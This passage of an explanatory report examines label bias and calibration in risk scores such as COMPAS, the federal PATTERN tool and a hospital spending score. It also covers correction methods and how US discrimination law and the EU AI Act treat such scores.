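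Blood tests can check most of these assumptions, and researchers had to measure the disease to produce the published estimates. But many hospitals can use those measurements, as long as their patients are similar to the ones studied.

For crime, Mikhaeil and colleagues applied the approach to the same invented policing example. Their model predicted offending nearly as well as a model trained on offending itself, and its errors had no correlation with neighborhood. It could do this because the researchers knew the true values and centered the priors on them. Arrest records alone reveal only the total relationship between policing and arrests,

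α + βγ,

where α is the direct effect of policing on arrests, β is the relationship between policing and offending, and γ is the effect of offending on arrests. Suppose the total is 0.4 and γ is 0.4. Then α could be 0.4 and β zero, which would mean that people in heavily policed neighborhoods offend no more than others. Or α could be 0.24 and β 0.4, which would mean that they offend more. The arrest records would be the same either way. When the researchers gave the model a wrong value of β, its errors became correlated with neighborhood again.

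They conclude that predictions of crime from arrests always reflect prior assumptions about crime. An ordinary model relies on such an assumption too, since it treats arrests as if they were crimes. A measurement model makes the assumption explicit, so a court can see how the scores change under other assumptions, as in the earlier calculations with hidden reoffenders, but the model can't show which assumption is right.

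### When the decision changes the outcome

Correcting a label is harder when the decision itself affects both the label and the target. A nurse's visits may improve a patient's health while adding to her bills and diagnoses. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, looked for this effect in the released hospital data by comparing how well cost identified medical need inside and outside the care program:

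| | Patients without the need whom cost wrongly identified | Patients with the need whom cost missed |
|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 64% | 13% |

Enrolled patients were more likely to have high costs whether or not they had the need, which is consistent with closer supervision. The program was small, so the overall rates were almost the same as the rates for patients outside it. In a larger program, a single correction for everyone could be badly wrong.

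Their method estimates the risk a person would face under a particular decision, such as not enrolling, and makes three adjustments:

1. **Treatment:** Train only on people who received that decision, because enrollment would have changed the others' outcomes.
2. **Selection:** Give more weight to people who rarely received it. If one in five patients like Ann stayed out of the program, and four in five patients like Beth did, Ann counts four times as much as Beth.
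3. **Label errors:** Adjust for cases that the label misses. If 100 patients are ill and doctors diagnose 80, each diagnosed patient counts as 1.25 ill patients and *minus* 0.25 healthy ones. The 80 then count as 100 ill patients, and the minus 20 healthy ones cancel out the 20 ill patients whom the records call healthy.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data. In one version, the label missed 40 percent of cases among untreated people, and the task was to predict what would happen without treatment:

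| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 54% |
| Correct labels, but no adjustment for treatment | 62% |
| Adjustment for treatment, but not for label errors | 51% |
| All three adjustments, with estimated error rates | 69% |
| All three adjustments, with known error rates | 74% |
| Training on the true outcomes without treatment | 77% |

Fixing only one problem left much of the error in place, and adjusting for treatment alone was slightly worse than doing nothing. Knowing the label's error rates also helped considerably.

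When nobody knows these rates, Guerdan and colleagues estimate them from two pieces of outside knowledge. A developer might know the true base rate, or that some people have no risk or are certain to have the outcome. They tried different combinations on data from Oregon's 2008 health insurance lottery, after adding label errors of a known size. Assuming that some people were certain to develop a chronic condition gave poor results, because the highest estimated risk was only about 85 percent. Even with perfect labels, that assumption would make it look as if the records missed 15 percent of cases. Combining the true base rate with the assumption that some people had almost no risk worked well.

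One method that Fogliato and colleagues tried on the COMPAS data also assumed that some people were certain to reoffend. The Oregon researchers could check the equivalent assumption because they had the original health outcomes, but there is no such check for COMPAS.

In its basic form, the method allows the label's error rates to differ between treated and untreated people but not between racial groups, so correcting label bias by race requires combining it with another technique. The method also requires that everyone had some chance of receiving either decision, and that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A lottery meets these two conditions by design, but court decisions often don't, because some defendants have no realistic chance of release and judges may respond to things they see in the courtroom that the data don't record.

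## How discrimination law and official reviews treat a calibrated score

American discrimination law has two main tests, and neither is directly about whether a score is calibrated. Under the first, an agency or a federally funded hospital breaks the law if it treats people worse because of their race, whether it uses race openly or chooses a neutral-looking rule in order to harm a racial group. Under the second, called disparate impact, a rule can be unlawful even without bad intent if it harms one group much more than another and has no adequate justification.

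### Calibration as a defense

Calibration is mostly irrelevant to a claim of intentional discrimination. Neither COMPAS nor the hospital score uses race, so a complainant would have to prove that someone chose the formula or the label *because* it would hurt Black people, not just that they knew it would. A badly calibrated score can therefore be lawful. The bank that scores applicants by zip code in order to turn away Black customers discriminates on purpose, which is unlawful even though its score passes a calibration test. Label bias counts only as evidence of intent. If a hospital kept using a spending label for years after learning its effect, that might help to show intent but would not be enough to prove it.

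Disparate-impact cases usually go through three steps:

1. The complainant shows that a particular practice falls much harder on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need.
3. The complainant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need with less harm to the group.

Calibration helps the defendant at the second step because it shows that the score predicts something equally well for each group. The plaintiff can answer that defense by pointing to label bias, since predicting spending accurately does not meet a hospital's need to find sick patients. Identifying label bias also gives the plaintiff an alternative to propose at the third step. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, that alternative would be a model trained on chronic conditions.

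Such a complaint could fail at the first step, though. A simple comparison of selection rates shows the hospital score favoring Black patients, and the harm appears only when equally ill patients are compared. The first step would be easier in a complaint against COMPAS, which flagged 59 percent of Black defendants in Broward County and 35 percent of white defendants. But it would be hard to prove that the label is flawed, because nobody can show how far arrests misstate offending.

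### COMPAS at sentencing

In the leading American case on COMPAS, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin used neither test. The defendant argued that a judge had violated his right to due process (fair legal procedure) by considering his risk scores.

Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three scales. The accompanying presentence report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to lock someone up. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. The two sentences came to six years of confinement and five of supervision.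 The judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the software took his sex into account. On July 13, 2016, the court rejected all three arguments by a 7–0 vote, with two concurrences (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016). It reasoned that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers in his report, which included 12 earlier arrests. It also accepted that treating men and women separately made the scores more accurate. The court did not decide whether COMPAS discriminates, because Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim.

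The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A score cannot determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison, and it cannot be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry four cautions:

- The company has kept the weights and the method of scoring secret.
- The score compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
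- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- Agencies must keep monitoring the tool and updating its norms as populations change.

The caution about race came partly from ProPublica's analysis, published less than two months earlier. This caution gives a judge little help, because a higher share of high scores in one group could come from a real difference in risk, a miscalibrated formula or a distorted label, and each would call for a different correction. A judge would not learn from the four cautions that "recidivism" in these studies usually means a new arrest. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin said it was in no position to judge the science, so it treated the evidence of accuracy as a reason for caution and ruled on neither calibration nor the label.

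### The federal prison score

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to build a risk assessment for federal prisoners and to review it every year for accuracy and racial neutrality. The assessment, called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), adds up points for age, criminal history, prison misconduct, completed programs and similar items, but does not use race. It has separate versions for men and women and for general and violent recidivism.

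A high PATTERN score can mean more time in prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, and those who stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments in a row earn 15. Over two years the difference can reach about 120 days. Prisoners at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before they can use their credits, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

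The latest review, according to the same report, is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (August 2024). It covered 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 30, 2019. The researchers calculated each person's score from old records, counted rearrests over three years, and compared people of different races who had the same score. The table gives each group's rearrest rate minus white people's rate, in percentage points. A minus sign means the score overstated the group's risk relative to white people, and differences in italics could be due to chance.

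| | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | *+0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | *−2.1* | *−9.9* | *−3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | *+1.4* | +11.1 | *+2.2* |

PATTERN is therefore not calibrated by race. For Black prisoners, its general scale overpredicts reoffending, while its violence scale underpredicts violent reoffending. The general scale's overprediction for Black men and women had also grown since the previous review.

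Two comparisons suggest that PATTERN's general scale was too harsh on Black men. Among men rated medium or high risk, 66 percent of Black men and 72 percent of white men were rearrested or returned to prison. The false positive rate was 41 percent for Black men and 19 percent for white men. Northpointe could answer the error rates ProPublica reported in Broward County by pointing out that flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, but the Justice Department cannot say the same of PATTERN's general scale.

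The reviewers treat different rearrest rates at the same score as racial bias, but not unequal shares of high scores, which they think could reflect real differences. On the general scale, 59 percent of Black men and 38 percent of white men were rated medium or high risk when they left prison. A disparate-impact case would start from those two percentages, and the accuracy of the scores would come up only later, as a justification.

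The label for general recidivism is any rearrest or return to federal prison within three years, excluding traffic offenses other than drunk driving. The label for violent recidivism is a rearrest for a violent act. The National Institute of Justice acknowledges concerns about using arrests, but the review did not test the label against any other outcome. In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to count reconvictions instead. More than two years later, GAO reported that it was too soon to tell whether the data would be usable.

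Without such a test, the size of the bias is uncertain even where its direction seems clear. Suppose that 50 percent of white men and 43 percent of Black men with a certain score are rearrested. If police catch 70 percent of white reoffenders and 80 percent of Black ones, then 71 percent of the white men and 54 percent of the Black men reoffended, and the bias against Black men is much larger than the review suggests. If the catch rates are reversed, the figures are about 63 and 61 percent, and most of the bias disappears. Counting reconvictions would not resolve this, because they also depend on whom the police catch.

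The First Step Act requires the department to reduce, as far as possible, any disparities it finds. In 2022 the attorney general changed the cut points between risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact, but the differences at equal scores remain. The department's duty to send Congress an annual report on the act expired in 2025, and GAO has asked Congress to consider extending the reporting requirement.

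### What federal rules ask of hospitals

The American rule that comes closest to addressing medical scores is a regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the regulation on May 6, 2024. It applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools," a term that covers anything from a paper flowchart to an AI system that supports clinical decisions, including decisions about who gets scarce resources.

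The regulation bars hospitals from discriminating through their use of such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The ban took effect on July 5, 2024, and the other two duties on May 1, 2025, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' letter *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). The letter lets hospitals choose their own methods, such as asking vendors about inputs, reading the medical literature, keeping a register of tools, training staff to override a score, or auditing results. Regulators would expect more from a large hospital with its own IT department than from a small practice.

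The duty to identify tools is badly suited to catching label bias. The spending score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied included age and sex, so a hospital would have to list it, but its inputs would not reveal a problem with race. One check suggested in the letter is to change a patient's recorded race and see whether the tool's output changes. The spending score would pass because it has no race field.

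In its explanation of the regulation in the Federal Register (2024), HHS noted that commenters had raised algorithms that use past spending to predict need and so select too few Black patients. The department still decided not to require hospitals to search for inputs that measure race indirectly, because there are so many. It added that a hospital that knows or should know that a tool could lead to discrimination should consult public sources or ask the developer. Published research counts as a source of such knowledge, and a widely reported study in *Science* would be hard to overlook. The letter also treats the pulse oximeter as a tool that may need correcting, even though the device has no race input. A patient could therefore use the general ban to complain about a biased label, but the regulation does not require hospitals to look for one.

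On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the wider regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register in June 2026 that the other provisions remain in force. The eCFR's *Title 45* still included the regulation on July 13, 2026.

### The retreat from disparate impact

Later that month, HHS weakened a different civil rights rule, which affects how much protection the Section 1557 ban provides. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids race discrimination in any program that receives federal money. For decades, agencies' regulations under Title VI also prohibited practices with a discriminatory *effect*. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself "prohibits only intentional discrimination," as quoted by the Commerce Department in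 the Federal Register (2026). The decision also barred individuals from suing over effects alone, which left enforcement of those regulations to the agencies.

Federal agencies are now abandoning disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating it as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025. According to the National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026), the Department of Transportation made the change on June 11, 2026, and the Labor Department on July 2. HHS announced its own version on July 23, effective immediately, and the Department of Education (2026) followed a day later.

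HHS argues that the old rules pushed hospitals and universities to balance their results by race to avoid trouble with regulators. Its office will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether someone discriminated on purpose. Looking for intent does little to address label bias, which typically comes from an ordinary choice made without race in mind.

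According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the HHS change applies only to Title VI. The Section 1557 regulation therefore stands, but a hospital could argue that a race complaint under Section 1557 now requires proof of intent too, because Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI.

Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law, and the Fair Housing Act still recognizes it, but neither law covers sentencing or medical care. State law can fill some of the gap. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets people sue state and local governments over methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, and California has a similar rule for programs that receive state money. A complainant would still have to show that the score caused the harm, which would be harder for a score used in court than for one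 used in a hospital.

### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how developers build a score, whether or not anyone complains about it. It bans systems that predict crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits. It classifies as "high-risk" other tools that police use to assess the risk of reoffending, systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, and systems that sort emergency patients.

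Article 10 of the act requires the data used to develop high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, particularly where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as they do when a system uses arrest data to direct police patrols.

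Developers must also state what they assume the data measure and represent, a duty that bears on the choice of label. The developer of a cost-based score for such a decision would have to write down that the score treats spending as a measure of need, and a regulator could ask for evidence. Showing that the score is calibrated to spending would not supply that evidence. But the article does not explain how to check the assumption when no better measure exists, so a developer who used arrests as a measure of crime could document the problem without being able to solve it.

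Under the act, these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027, at the latest, for the kinds of tools described here.

### Race as an input

Calibration within racial groups sometimes requires a score to use race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a diabetes score without race understates the risk of Asian patients and overstates that of white patients, because Asian patients tend to develop the disease at a lower weight. The following example uses invented rates, equal numbers of white and Asian patients, and the 1.5 percent threshold at which screening becomes worthwhile:

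| Patients of the same age and weight | White patients' risk | Asian patients' risk | Score without race | Decision without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier | 1.0% | 2.6% | 1.8% | Screen everyone |
| Lighter | 0.6% | 1.8% | 1.2% | Screen no one |

If the score leaves out race, the clinic tests heavier white patients for little benefit and misses lighter Asian patients who should be tested. A score that includes race would avoid both mistakes, but it would still be calibrated only to the label it was trained on. When that label is a doctor's diagnosis, the model understates Asian patients' risk even if it includes race.

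Medicine has been moving away from such inputs. A catalog cited in the Federal Register lists 39 risk calculators that use race or ethnicity, six laboratory tests with different normal ranges by race, and 15 drugs with race-based recommendations. The best-known example is an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. It gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same result, so they looked healthier, and fewer of them were referred to specialists or placed on transplant lists. In 2021, kidney specialists recommended a version without race. By January 2023, the board of the US transplant network had approved changes to the waiting times of patients whom the old equation had delayed.

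The kidney equation's use of race deprived Black patients of care, while a diabetes score that uses race brings more screening to groups at higher risk. A general rule against using race would therefore help patients in the first case and hurt them in the second. The HHS Office for Civil Rights does not forbid race as an input, but it calls race "more suspect" than age. A hospital that keeps the old kidney equation must try to ensure that no patient recorded as Black loses a referral that the same patient would have received if recorded as non-Black, which largely cancels the race adjustment. By the same reasoning, a white patient could object that the clinic would have offered him a diabetes test if it had recorded him as Asian.

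The legal risk is greater in criminal justice, where the government makes the decision and courts let it classify people by race only for the strongest reasons. The Justice Department could make PATTERN better calibrated by adding race to the formula. Black men's general scores would go down and Native American men's would go up, so some Native American prisoners would earn less credit than white prisoners with identical records. The department already uses separate formulas for men and women, and the Wisconsin court accepted a similar practice in COMPAS, but courts allow distinctions by sex much more readily than distinctions by race.

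A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict by directly measuring the factor that race stands in for. For example, doctors can estimate kidney function more accurately without race if they add a second blood marker, cystatin C. Where no such measure exists, a hospital or court that leaves race out may have to accept some miscalibration by race. It would still need to record race separately to measure that miscalibration. Under strict conditions, the EU act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias.
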